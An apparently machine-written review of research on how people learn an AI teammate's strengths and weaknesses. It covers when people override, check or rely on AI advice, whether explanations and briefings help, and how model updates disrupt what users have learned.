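The number of rounds is only a rough guide to how much people play, because rounds differ in length. The 20 episodes in Cramped Room fit into an experiment of about 15 minutes. The single game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* lasted four minutes, longer than five 40-second episodes of the NestRL experiment combined. Researchers with recordings of such long games could check whether people learned between the first minute and the last.

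Rankings from such short encounters apply only to a first meeting. In the harder of two kitchens, for example, people scored 38 per cent higher with Chaudhary and colleagues' new agent than with the previous best agent. But an agent with strange, regular habits might do badly in the first round and well in the twentieth, once its partner has learned them.

Even a second round with the same kind of agent might not help players learn its habits, because they may be playing with a different agent. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each person, and Chaudhary and colleagues drew from five. Drawing at random keeps one lucky or unlucky training run from deciding the result. To study learning, they would have to give each person the same agent every time.

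*CooT* paired people with four agents, one of which was a simple imitation of other agents that carried nothing over from one round to the next. Any rise in people's scores with that agent over the eight rounds must therefore have come from the people. However, the study's episode-by-episode curves show its own agent adapting to simulated partners, not people's scores.

### Studies over weeks and months

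Few experiments have followed people and an agent for more than one session. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) concludes that few studies address how these teams develop, which makes it hard to predict whether a team's organisation will last.

*Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions. Each team kept the same AI teammate throughout, which was a "Cognitive Agent" for nine teams and a "Supportive Agent" for eight. The researchers collected the chat, a survey and spoken reflections every week. Students found the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session, including the first, so this opinion did not depend on weeks of working with it. Helpfulness ratings don't measure whether students became better at predicting what their agent would do.

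*Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) covers a longer period, five months in which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used an AI teammate. The agent had its own account, joined team chats and could work in shared documents and code. It gave over 11,000 responses, or about five per team per working day if spread evenly, which should be plenty to learn from.

The researchers who studied the users joined the project after the company had deployed the agent, so they could ask people what they had come to think of it but were too late to record what they expected at the start. The chat logs might still contain signs of learning. If people found the agent unreliable at some kind of request, they would probably have made fewer such requests over the months or given it more detailed instructions. Requests could also have fallen because the work changed or people lost interest, so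 researchers would need to check whether requests the agent handled well fell as much.

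## When do people cover for the agent instead of relying on it?

People who know an agent's weakness can cover for it in two ways. They can override the agent and do the work themselves, or they can compensate by changing their own work so that the weakness does less harm. Both take effort, which is wasted if the agent would have got the case right.

### What should decide the choice

Suppose a right answer earns G and a wrong one loses L. The AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, and doing the work costs the person c in time and effort. Relying on the AI then earns pG − (1 − p)L on average, while doing the work oneself earns qG − (1 − q)L − c. Relying is better when

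p > q − c / (G + L).

The 80 per cent threshold in Marvin's game is a special case. The compute button was always right, so q was 1. Players who pressed it gave up the 4 cents for a right answer, so c was 4 cents. The table keeps G at 4 cents and changes the other values.

| Person's own accuracy | Cost of doing the work | Loss from an error | Rely if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
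| 100% | 4 cents | 16 cents | 80% of the time |
| 90% | 4 cents | 16 cents | 70% |
| 90% | 1 cent | 16 cents | 85% |
| 90% | 4 cents | 4 cents | 40% |

Often there is a third option, which is to check the AI's answer and correct it if necessary. If checking costs k and reveals a share d of the AI's errors, it pays when

(1 − p) × d × (G + L) > k.

If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person catches half of its errors, and a right answer earns 20 cents more than a wrong one, checking an answer is worth an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 cent. Skilled people do the work better themselves and also gain more from checking, because they catch more of the AI's mistakes.

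Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so people act on their beliefs about them. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, for example, people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted whether they let it answer.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay to use an AI after seeing it fail. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they wrote the instructions themselves. Each successful diagram earned them 50 cents. For each new diagram, the program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool.

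Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. If the tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance is worth 45 cents to someone who doesn't mind risk.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a chance at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after more errors, but only by about 6 cents when the value fell by 20 cents. They may have doubted that ten attempts revealed the tool's true success rate. They may also have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower every bid and make the tool's record matter less.

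The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off the tool more than errors on hard ones, because easy errors would make it seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and the researchers estimated it at about a cent, less than the effect of two additional errors. They had planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

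Easy errors did lower people's general opinion of AI slightly more, according to a survey before and after the task. This fits the earlier finding that people judge an AI more harshly for failing where a human would have succeeded, though a lower opinion does not necessarily change how much they will pay.

The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five easy errors, they bid about 9 cents less than people who did so every day or week. The researchers found this only when they explored the data afterwards. The result also compares subgroups within just one of six conditions, yet its standard error is about as small as the one for the whole sample. The analysis may have treated each person's bids as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

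In this experiment, people could either use the tool or keep the money. They couldn't draw the diagram themselves for the same reward, so the bids show when people decline to use an AI, but not when they take over its work.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), many people chose to do the work themselves instead of using an algorithm, even though this cost them money. The paper coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than a human does.

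In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application forms to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They had to make the forecasts either way, so choosing the model saved no work. Only the difference between p and q should have mattered, and the model was the better choice on that basis. It would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

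In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even in the study where the alternative was another person's forecasts. In three of the four, the effect was significant even among people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster.

People judged the model more harshly than they judged themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and people who had heard that thoughtful analysts built it may have expected better. But seeing their own results, which were worse, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human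 chose the human.

People's confidence in their own skill had a separate effect on whether they chose the model. In the second study, some people earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5 or were paid by their average error. Those with the 20-percentile target were more confident in themselves than the others (3.2 against 2.7) but about equally confident in the model. They chose the model less often, even though it would have earned them more.

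These participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole set, so they could not use the model for most students and override it for a few. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A user who insists on making small changes may therefore be relying on the AI more than one who can't make changes and stops using it.

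People do not start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst's participants also trusted the model more than themselves until they saw it make mistakes, so the two results are compatible. The harsher judgement of algorithms' errors may also depend on what people regard as normal. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) explored this with 1,199 people and proposes presenting the algorithm as the conventional choice to reduce the bias.

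### When people knew more but corrected less

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports results suggesting that people who understand an AI better are worse at catching its mistakes, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing tools had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. When they pressed the Tab key, an assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The program randomly chose two of every five suggestions and put a spelling or grammar mistake in each. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked.

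| | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz about the assistant, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Mistaken suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

If people had accepted suggestions at random, 40 per cent of the ones they accepted would have contained a mistake. Both groups therefore avoided some mistakes, but the group that knew more avoided fewer. That group's finished letters also had more errors, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

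The evidence is not strong. Two thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of those who saw the long one. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in mistaken suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.07). They reported no such adjustment for the errors in the finished letters, which include mistakes people made on their own. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, and 22 per cent of the suggestions accepted after the short video contained mistakes, compared with 11 per cent after the long one.

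Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, also recorded how much checking people did. Their 80 participants managed relief for a storm-hit city. In each of 12 rounds, they placed food and a generator on a map. One AI suggested a site for the food, and another suggested a site for the generator. Each AI was right half the time and supplied a summary map of flooding and no-go areas.

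For half the participants, the two AIs worked inconsistently and produced conflicting summaries. For the rest, the summaries always matched but were wrong in six of the 12 rounds. Some people in each half were briefed on whether the AIs were consistent with each other and how this affected the maps. The researchers call this knowledge a team model.

When the summaries conflicted, people without the briefing chose better sites on average. They opened more of the maps, took longer and followed the AIs' suggestions less often. People with the briefing found the task less demanding. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing initially gave people an illusion of understanding, which they overcame with practice. Scores rose by about 1.0 percentage point per round with the briefing and 0.6 without it, each with a margin of 0.4 either way. That difference could easily be chance, so it is unclear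 whether people with the briefing would have caught up.

When the summaries matched, people without the briefing again checked more, but their decisions were no better. Checking helped only when it could reveal a mistake. Half the time, both summaries contained the same mistake and the correct version wasn't available, so comparing them revealed nothing, and d in the formula for checking was close to zero.

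### Why trust can rise faster than vigilance

The same formula suggests how learning about an AI could make people less careful. Suppose a person can spot half of an AI's errors by checking, and believes the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. With 20 cents at stake, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 cents. If an explanation leads them to believe the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a check is worth 1 cent, and they should stop checking if it takes 1.5 cents' worth of effort. They would have to spot all the AI's errors, instead of half, for a check to be worth 2 cents again.

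An explanation can raise someone's opinion of an AI in every case within minutes, but spotting errors takes practice and attention each time. The longer video explained how the assistant used the text to produce suggestions, which doesn't help people find spelling mistakes that the program inserted at random. Learning an error boundary, however, raises trust in some cases and lowers it in others. A worker who knew that Marvin failed on small circles could override it on those and rely on it for everything else.

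Feedback affects how long misplaced trust lasts. Marvin's workers lost 16 cents as soon as they accepted a wrong recommendation, and the relief managers saw a score after every round. Someone who sends a letter containing an assistant's mistake may never hear about it and so have no reason to trust the assistant less.

This account is still a hypothesis. Rismani and colleagues offer overtrust as one of several interpretations, and the higher ease-of-use rating was no longer significant once they corrected for testing several ratings. They also suggest that people who saw the longer video may have focused more on what the suggestions said than on the spelling, or that people may reasonably have preferred a quick letter to a perfect one.

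### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

On average, people and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two alone. If people covered for the AI only when they should, the pair would do at least as well, apart from the effort that covering takes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers, but only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. Both papers report differences in units of standard deviations.

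| The two together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 | not reported |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 | not reported |

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored the same as the AI. So when a person scores below their AI adviser, their overrides have, on balance, lowered the score.

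Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Overriding about 9 per cent of the recommendations at random would have lowered the AI's accuracy by the same four points. In the same experiment, people were better than the AI at identifying birds (81 per cent against 73), and people with the AI reached 90 per cent.

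The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Overriding the AI well may also be harder when it is much stronger than the person. An override helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right about that case, and someone who is right 55 per cent of the time has to find the few cases where they have the better chance.

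The design of the experiments may explain some of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In studies where researchers told participants the right answers, the person and the AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below in studies where they did not. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the studies had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence that feedback helps people choose when to override the AI is tentative.

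Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance. In those three, the pair outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.22, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better relative to their stronger member alone than pairs that didn't (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

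### Covering for an agent in a shared workspace

A person with an AI adviser can see its answer before deciding whether to override it. In a game like Overcooked, the agent acts without the player's approval, so the player often has to cover for it before knowing whether it will fail. Suppose fetching a plate takes a player 6 timesteps, and the pair loses 20 timesteps if nobody fetches one. Covering for the agent saves time on average if the agent fails to fetch the plate more than 6/20, or 30 per cent, of the time.

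The player then spends the 6 timesteps every time, even when the agent would have fetched the plate. They may also stop learning about the agent, because once the plate is there, they can't tell whether the agent would have brought one. A player who started covering after two unlucky episodes might keep covering for the rest of the game. Leaving the plate to the agent now and then would test whether covering is still necessary, at the risk of a delay.

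Covering for an agent can also hide its weakness from anyone who judges it by the team's score. In this invented example, agent A often forgets plates, while agent B doesn't have that problem but is slow.

| Dishes per episode | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| With a player who has learned to cover | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| With a newcomer | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A researcher who tested only experienced players would rank A first, even though A makes players do extra work and would do worse with someone new. Similarly, a cover letter whose author fixed all of the assistant's mistakes looks just like one where the assistant made none, but you could tell them apart from a record of the edits.

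A team score is therefore not enough to judge an agent whose partners know it well. McDonald and Gonzalez recorded the share of dishes each cook delivered, which partly shows who did the work. But that share can't identify covering on its own, since people in their experiment delivered more and more soup with an agent that was good at delivering. Replacing the experienced player with a scripted cook that does its own job and never covers for its partner would be a more direct test. If the score fell much further with agent A than with agent B, the player had probably been making up for A's weakness.

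## Do explanations and briefings speed up the learning?

Players who cover for an agent's weakness have usually discovered it by losing time or soup during play. The agent could prevent some of these losses by announcing what it is about to do, or someone who knows the agent could brief players before they start. Researchers have tried both, but most of their experiments measure how well people perform while they have the help, not what they know once it is removed.

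### A cook that announces its next job

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied explainable AI (XAI) by pairing 38 people with an agent in the Counter Circuit kitchen for four 80-second sessions. The agent was silent for 14 people. Another 14 saw short messages about the agent's current job at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard the same messages in a computer voice.

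The messages came from the agent's own policy, which has two parts. A manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and a worker chooses the moves that carry it out. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) introduced this architecture, called HA². The manager's choices can serve as messages because they have names that people can read, whereas many neural networks that play Overcooked-AI output only the next move, such as "up" or "left".

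In a pilot, a constant stream of these names overwhelmed the players. The final version made announcements only at certain moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way or the agent was about to add the last onion to a pot, and it waited at least six seconds between announcements.

| | Silent | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score per session | 125 | 113 | 116 |
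| Improvement per session | 4.6 points | 8.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Bond with the agent, out of 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Neither the scores nor the rates of improvement differed significantly. When the researchers combined the text and audio groups and compared them with the silent group, p was 0.14 for the score and 0.09 for improvement. The researchers suggest that announcements may help people adapt to an agent faster without raising the level they finally reach.

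The announcements look less helpful when the averages and slopes are considered together. A straight line through the silent group's scores rises from about 118 points in the first session to 132 in the fourth. The audio group's line rises from 99 to 133, and the text group's from 101 to 125. People who heard announcements improved faster because they started about one soup behind, and by the fourth session they had only caught up. People who read them were still slightly behind.

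Perhaps the announcements distracted players at first, and the players then learned to cope with them. The groups with announcements may also have had weaker players or an unlucky first session, in which case their scores would have risen more steeply anyway. The sample is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in improvement runs from about −1 to +10 points per session, so the announcements could have done nothing or helped a great deal.

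Several players in the text group reported not noticing the messages until later sessions, and one noticed them only in the last. That player got their best score in that session, but the messages may not be the reason, since scores tended to rise in every group. Players can't have learned from messages they didn't see, so some of the text group's improvement must have come from something else.

### Intentions without commitment

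The clearest result was that audio lowered people's sense of a bond with the agent. The difference remained significant after correction for the 13 ratings the researchers compared, and the audio group's rating was significantly lower than each of the other two groups' ratings.

Fernandes and Sardinha propose that spoken announcements led players to expect their partner to do what it announced. But the manager chooses a subtask at every timestep, ten times a second in this experiment. Each announcement reports one of those choices, and the manager makes at least 60 more before the next announcement. Most of these may repeat the announced subtask, but the manager can switch before the worker has finished it.

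Suppose a pot needs one more onion and the agent announces that it will bring one. The player puts down their own onion and goes to fetch a dish. This changes the manager's input, so the manager may switch to another subtask and leave the pot unfinished. In that case, the player responded sensibly to the announcement but is worse off than if they had ignored it.

A silent agent doesn't create expectations by announcing its plans, and players can overlook text. Even so, one person in the text group complained that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A" and then did something else. This player learned that the messages were unreliable, which was not what they were meant to teach, and began to watch the agent's actions instead.

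The explanation fits the players' comments, but the researchers did not report how often the agent abandoned a subtask it had announced. They also acknowledge that the voice varied between browsers and that an unpleasant voice alone could have lowered the ratings. Recordings of the games could be used to count the broken announcements each player heard. If the explanation is right, players who heard more of them should have reported a weaker bond. A stronger test would compare this agent with one that finishes every subtask it announces.

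### Is a manager and a worker enough?

The two-part design might make an agent easier to learn even if it never announces anything. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained the worker separately, with a reward of +1 for completing its assigned subtask and −1 for interacting with the wrong thing. The manager earned points for soups but could not control individual moves. This made it hard for either part to pick up the kind of habit that agents trained as a single network sometimes develop, such as holding on to an onion until the partner stands in a particular square and faces a particular way.

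In two online experiments, with 47 and 24 people, the researchers compared HA² agents with single-network agents that had trained with the same kinds of partner. Teams of one person and one HA² agent scored over 18 per cent higher. People also rated the HA² agents easier to understand, and preferred them in 58 per cent of comparisons in one experiment and 65 per cent in the other.

These ratings don't show that people could predict the agents better. Each person played only one 80-second round with each agent in each kitchen, and nobody had to say what an agent would do next. People may also find an agent more understandable when the game is going well. Scores probably don't fully explain the ratings, since agents trained with an imitation of a human were rated higher than agents trained with a population of other agents, even though they generally scored lower. However, different people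 rated the two groups of agents.

The player sees the cook move but never sees the manager's choices. In Popowski and colleagues' theory, a simple idea such as "It's fetching an onion" allows good predictions as long as the agent acts on it. If the manager drops the onion subtask when the cook is halfway across the kitchen, a player who had correctly guessed the subtask will still be in the wrong place.

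An agent with this structure can also develop habits in which jobs it does. Fernandes and Sardinha used the original worker but trained their own manager by self-play in the one kitchen. A manager trained that way could, for example, come to rely on its partner to fetch all the dishes, even if its choices were easy to read. Their experiment doesn't show whether the structure helped, because it didn't include a single-network agent for comparison.

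### Showing the agent's next moves

Another way to inform players is to show them predictions of the agent's next actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate neural network on recordings of an Overcooked agent's games. It used the last ten timesteps to predict the agent's next three actions, which the game drew on the kitchen floor as a trail of arrows and icons. Because the predictor learns from recorded play, this method works even when people can't interpret the agent's own network.

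Each of the 87 participants saw either real predictions of the agent's actions, random ones or none. Everyone played two episodes in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with a population-trained agent. In games with people, the predictor got 60 to 82 per cent of the self-play agent's actions right and 77 to 87 per cent of the population-trained agent's, depending on the kitchen.

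In four of the five kitchens, people who saw real predictions scored significantly higher than people who saw none. Random arrows brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from what the arrows predicted, not from having more to look at. The exception was a large kitchen called Clear Division, where most pairs had one cook filling the pots and the other serving. Their routes hardly crossed, so knowing the agent's next step helped little.

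Timing and placement may explain why these predictions helped when the announcements in Counter Circuit apparently didn't. The game ran at five timesteps a second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds, which is long enough to step out of someone's way but too short to plan a soup. If the agent changed course, the arrows could change almost at once, whereas an announcement could stay wrong for several seconds. The arrows also appeared where players were already looking. The experiments differed in other ways, including size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

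Wang and colleagues also asked players how well they could predict the agent's intentions. The group with real predictions gave higher ratings than the other two. However, the analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings from different kitchens as coming from different people, which would overstate the certainty of the result. Players also answered right after an episode with the arrows on the screen, so a high rating could just mean that the arrows were easy to read.

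The higher scores also don't show that people learned the agent's habits. They might have learned less, just as drivers who follow a navigation system may not learn the route. To find out, researchers could turn the arrows off for a final episode. If players had learned from the arrows, they should still do better than people who had always played without them. The same test would work for spoken announcements.

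### Novices and experts

An explanation can help someone make better predictions but still slow them down. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports this result for people working with a robot in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The person had to build an 89-piece house while the robot collected wood and stone and made some of the tools.

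The robot chose each action using a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions. One version of the display showed only the resulting action, such as "Chop Birch Wood". Another showed the whole tree with the current path highlighted, and a third gave no explanation.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the robot made decisions. Only the tree significantly improved their answers about what the robot would do next or in other circumstances.

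Then 30 different people built the house with the robot, once with each display. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished fastest with the short phrase, and the tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations, and longer still when the display included the robot's guess about what the expert was doing.

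Paleja and colleagues attribute this to the attention that a decision tree requires. Players aren't placing blocks while they study the tree, and experts had less to gain from it because the robot was already designed to fit in with the player. People rated robots with the tree as more intelligent and as better teammates, even though the tree had not made anyone faster.

The labels "novice" and "expert" are relative. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the researchers divided them into the two groups after looking at the data. The researchers had also told people that the three robots were different, although all had the same policy, so players had little reason to apply what they learned in one game to another. Because people played only one game with each display, the experiment compares how much having an explanation helped, not how quickly people learned with it.

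Fernandes and Sardinha see a parallel with their own players, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Experienced players may work out a good routine quickly and then find announcements a nuisance. But Paleja's experiment defined an expert as someone who was fast at the task itself, which is different from being familiar with games in general.

### Briefings about where an AI fails

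In decision tasks, a briefing can describe the AI's error boundary, which is more direct than explaining the AI. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people an AI's error boundary with nine examples. Participants answered questions about short passages or pressed a button to let the AI answer. The simulated AI was always right about some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong about the others.

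An algorithm picked the nine examples so that each represented a group of similar questions. For each example, people gave an answer, found out whether they and the AI were right, and saw two contrasting questions and a list of typical words from the group. They then wrote a rule in their own words. The rules stayed on the screen during a 15-question test without feedback.

Half of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Some of the other people's rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the real topic was musicians, and some had nothing to do with the topics. In a comparison group that studied examples with the most influential words highlighted, 14 of 50 found the right rules.

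The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the words of people's final answers matched the correct ones.

| | Overall | When they answered themselves | When they let the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught, everyone | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught, wrote the right rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, wrote wrong rules | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Teaching made almost no difference overall, but the comparison favored the untaught group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. People who wrote the right rules did better than those who didn't, though they may also have been more careful readers.

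The last column is the most surprising. The AI was never wrong on its good topics, so anyone who followed the correct rules should have scored close to 100 when they let it answer, at least on the nine topics covered. People who had those rules in front of them often did not follow them, and scored 53.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) generated the rules automatically instead of having learners write them. Their program looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on a real AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and the program searched for cases that the description wrongly included or left out. One description was at first a highway at night in various weather. After the program found a busy city street that resembled it, the language model added that the highway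 was clear and uncongested.

People learned these rules through practice cases with feedback, and repeated the cases they got wrong. They also received a card showing the AI's accuracy overall and on particular kinds of case. This onboarding raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs by 5.2 per cent compared with no onboarding, but had no effect when they answered exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. People did worse on the exam questions when they were shown the program's recommendations without any onboarding.

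People may not have had much to learn, because in the traffic-light task the AI alone was right 78 per cent of the time, and a simulated team that used ten of the program's rules was right only about 82 per cent.

In Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants did not have to remember any rules. The 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI they were told was 90 per cent accurate, and others had the same AI and saw a note whenever a case belonged to a group the AI handled badly. The note gave the AI's accuracy for that group and appeared on 10 of the 30 cases.

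The notes could raise accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes where a note appeared and relied on the AI more where none did. The benefit varied between tasks, since a warning helps little if the mistake is already obvious or the person can't find the right answer either. The notes did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they thought it was.

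The notes also avoid a problem in the more recent test by Stringham and colleagues (2025), where people seemed to apply written descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit. Each affected case has its own note, so people don't have to decide which cases a description covers.

### Being told or finding out

None of these experiments compared a briefing with unaided discovery on the same task, so the closest comparison is across separate studies.

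| How people learned where the AI fails | Practice or time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Playing with feedback, one-sided errors (Bansal and colleagues) | About 45 rounds for one worker | Nearly all choices correct by the end |
| Nine guided examples (Mozannar and colleagues, 2021) | About 10 extra minutes | Half found the right rules, and many did not follow them |
| Written descriptions (Stringham and colleagues) | Reading time | Better in some subjects, worse in others |
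| A note on each affected case (Cabrera and colleagues) | A sentence per case | Better in some tasks |

Discovery looks surprisingly good here, but the conditions were easy. The workers paired with Marvin could see every relevant feature, had only one region to find, and lost money as soon as they got it wrong. The researchers also excluded the lowest scorers.

Marvin's payoffs allow an estimate of what a briefing would be worth. A worker who accepts four wrong recommendations about small circles before spotting the pattern loses 64 cents that a briefing could have saved. At 3 cents per object, the average under perfect play, earning that back takes about 21 objects. A briefing is therefore worth having if people understand it and it takes less time than judging 21 objects.

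The guided examples would take much longer to save as much time as they take. Taught people spent about 36 seconds on each test question and untaught people about 37. Even if that small difference is real, it would take around 500 questions to recover ten minutes of teaching. The people who wrote the right rules averaged 32 seconds, so they would need about 125 questions. A longer briefing makes more sense for someone who will use the same AI for months, or where a single mistake has serious consequences.

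A wrong briefing can also be harder to correct than a wrong guess. Suppose someone tells a worker that Marvin fails on all small objects, when he fails only on small circles. If small squares make up a quarter of the objects, computing them all wastes an average of 1 cent per object, a third of what the worker would earn with perfect play. As with any over-generalized model, the worker can't detect the mistake from their earnings. A worker with no briefing would probably have accepted a few recommendations about small squares and seen that they were correct.

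## What happens to the learned picture when the agent changes?

Even a correct picture of an AI can go out of date when developers replace the model. A new version that is better overall may still fail on cases the old one got right. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how such updates affect people who have learned when to rely on an AI.

A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The software is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and continues to trust the software's predictions for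 those patients.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how far a new model preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right).

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors, and 0 if it fails on everything the old one got right.

An update can also be compatible with one person's mental model. This requires the updated AI to be right in every case where that person trusts the AI and the old version was right. New errors don't harm someone who always handles those cases without the AI.

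Suppose a user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one and gets 0 for doing the work themselves, as in Marvin's assembly-line game. The old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user knows which ones. They accept those 80 and earn 320 cents.

The new model is right on 72 of the trusted 80 cases and 18 of the other 20, for a total of 90. Its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. A user who keeps the old picture earns 72 × 4 = 288 cents from right answers and loses 8 × 16 = 128 cents on wrong ones. That leaves 160 cents, half of what the team earned before the update, even though the AI is now more accurate.

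| What the user does | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 80 cases they learned to trust | 320 cents | 160 cents |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 200 |
| Accepts exactly the cases the current model gets right | 320 | 360 |

The update helps a user who has learned nothing and accepts everything, but hurts one who had learned the old boundary perfectly. After the update, the first user earns more than the second.

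If the second user works through 100 cases with the old picture before learning the new boundary, they lose 160 cents compared with having no update. They then earn 40 cents more per 100 cases than they did before the update, so they need another 400 cases to make up the loss.

### What happened when Marvin changed

Bansal and colleagues tested this with workers who judged 150 objects with Marvin's help. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. After 75 objects, some workers got a version that was right 85 per cent of the time.

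For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue ones. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right.

Workers scored higher after a compatible update than with no update. After an incompatible update, they scored lower than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn the boundary.

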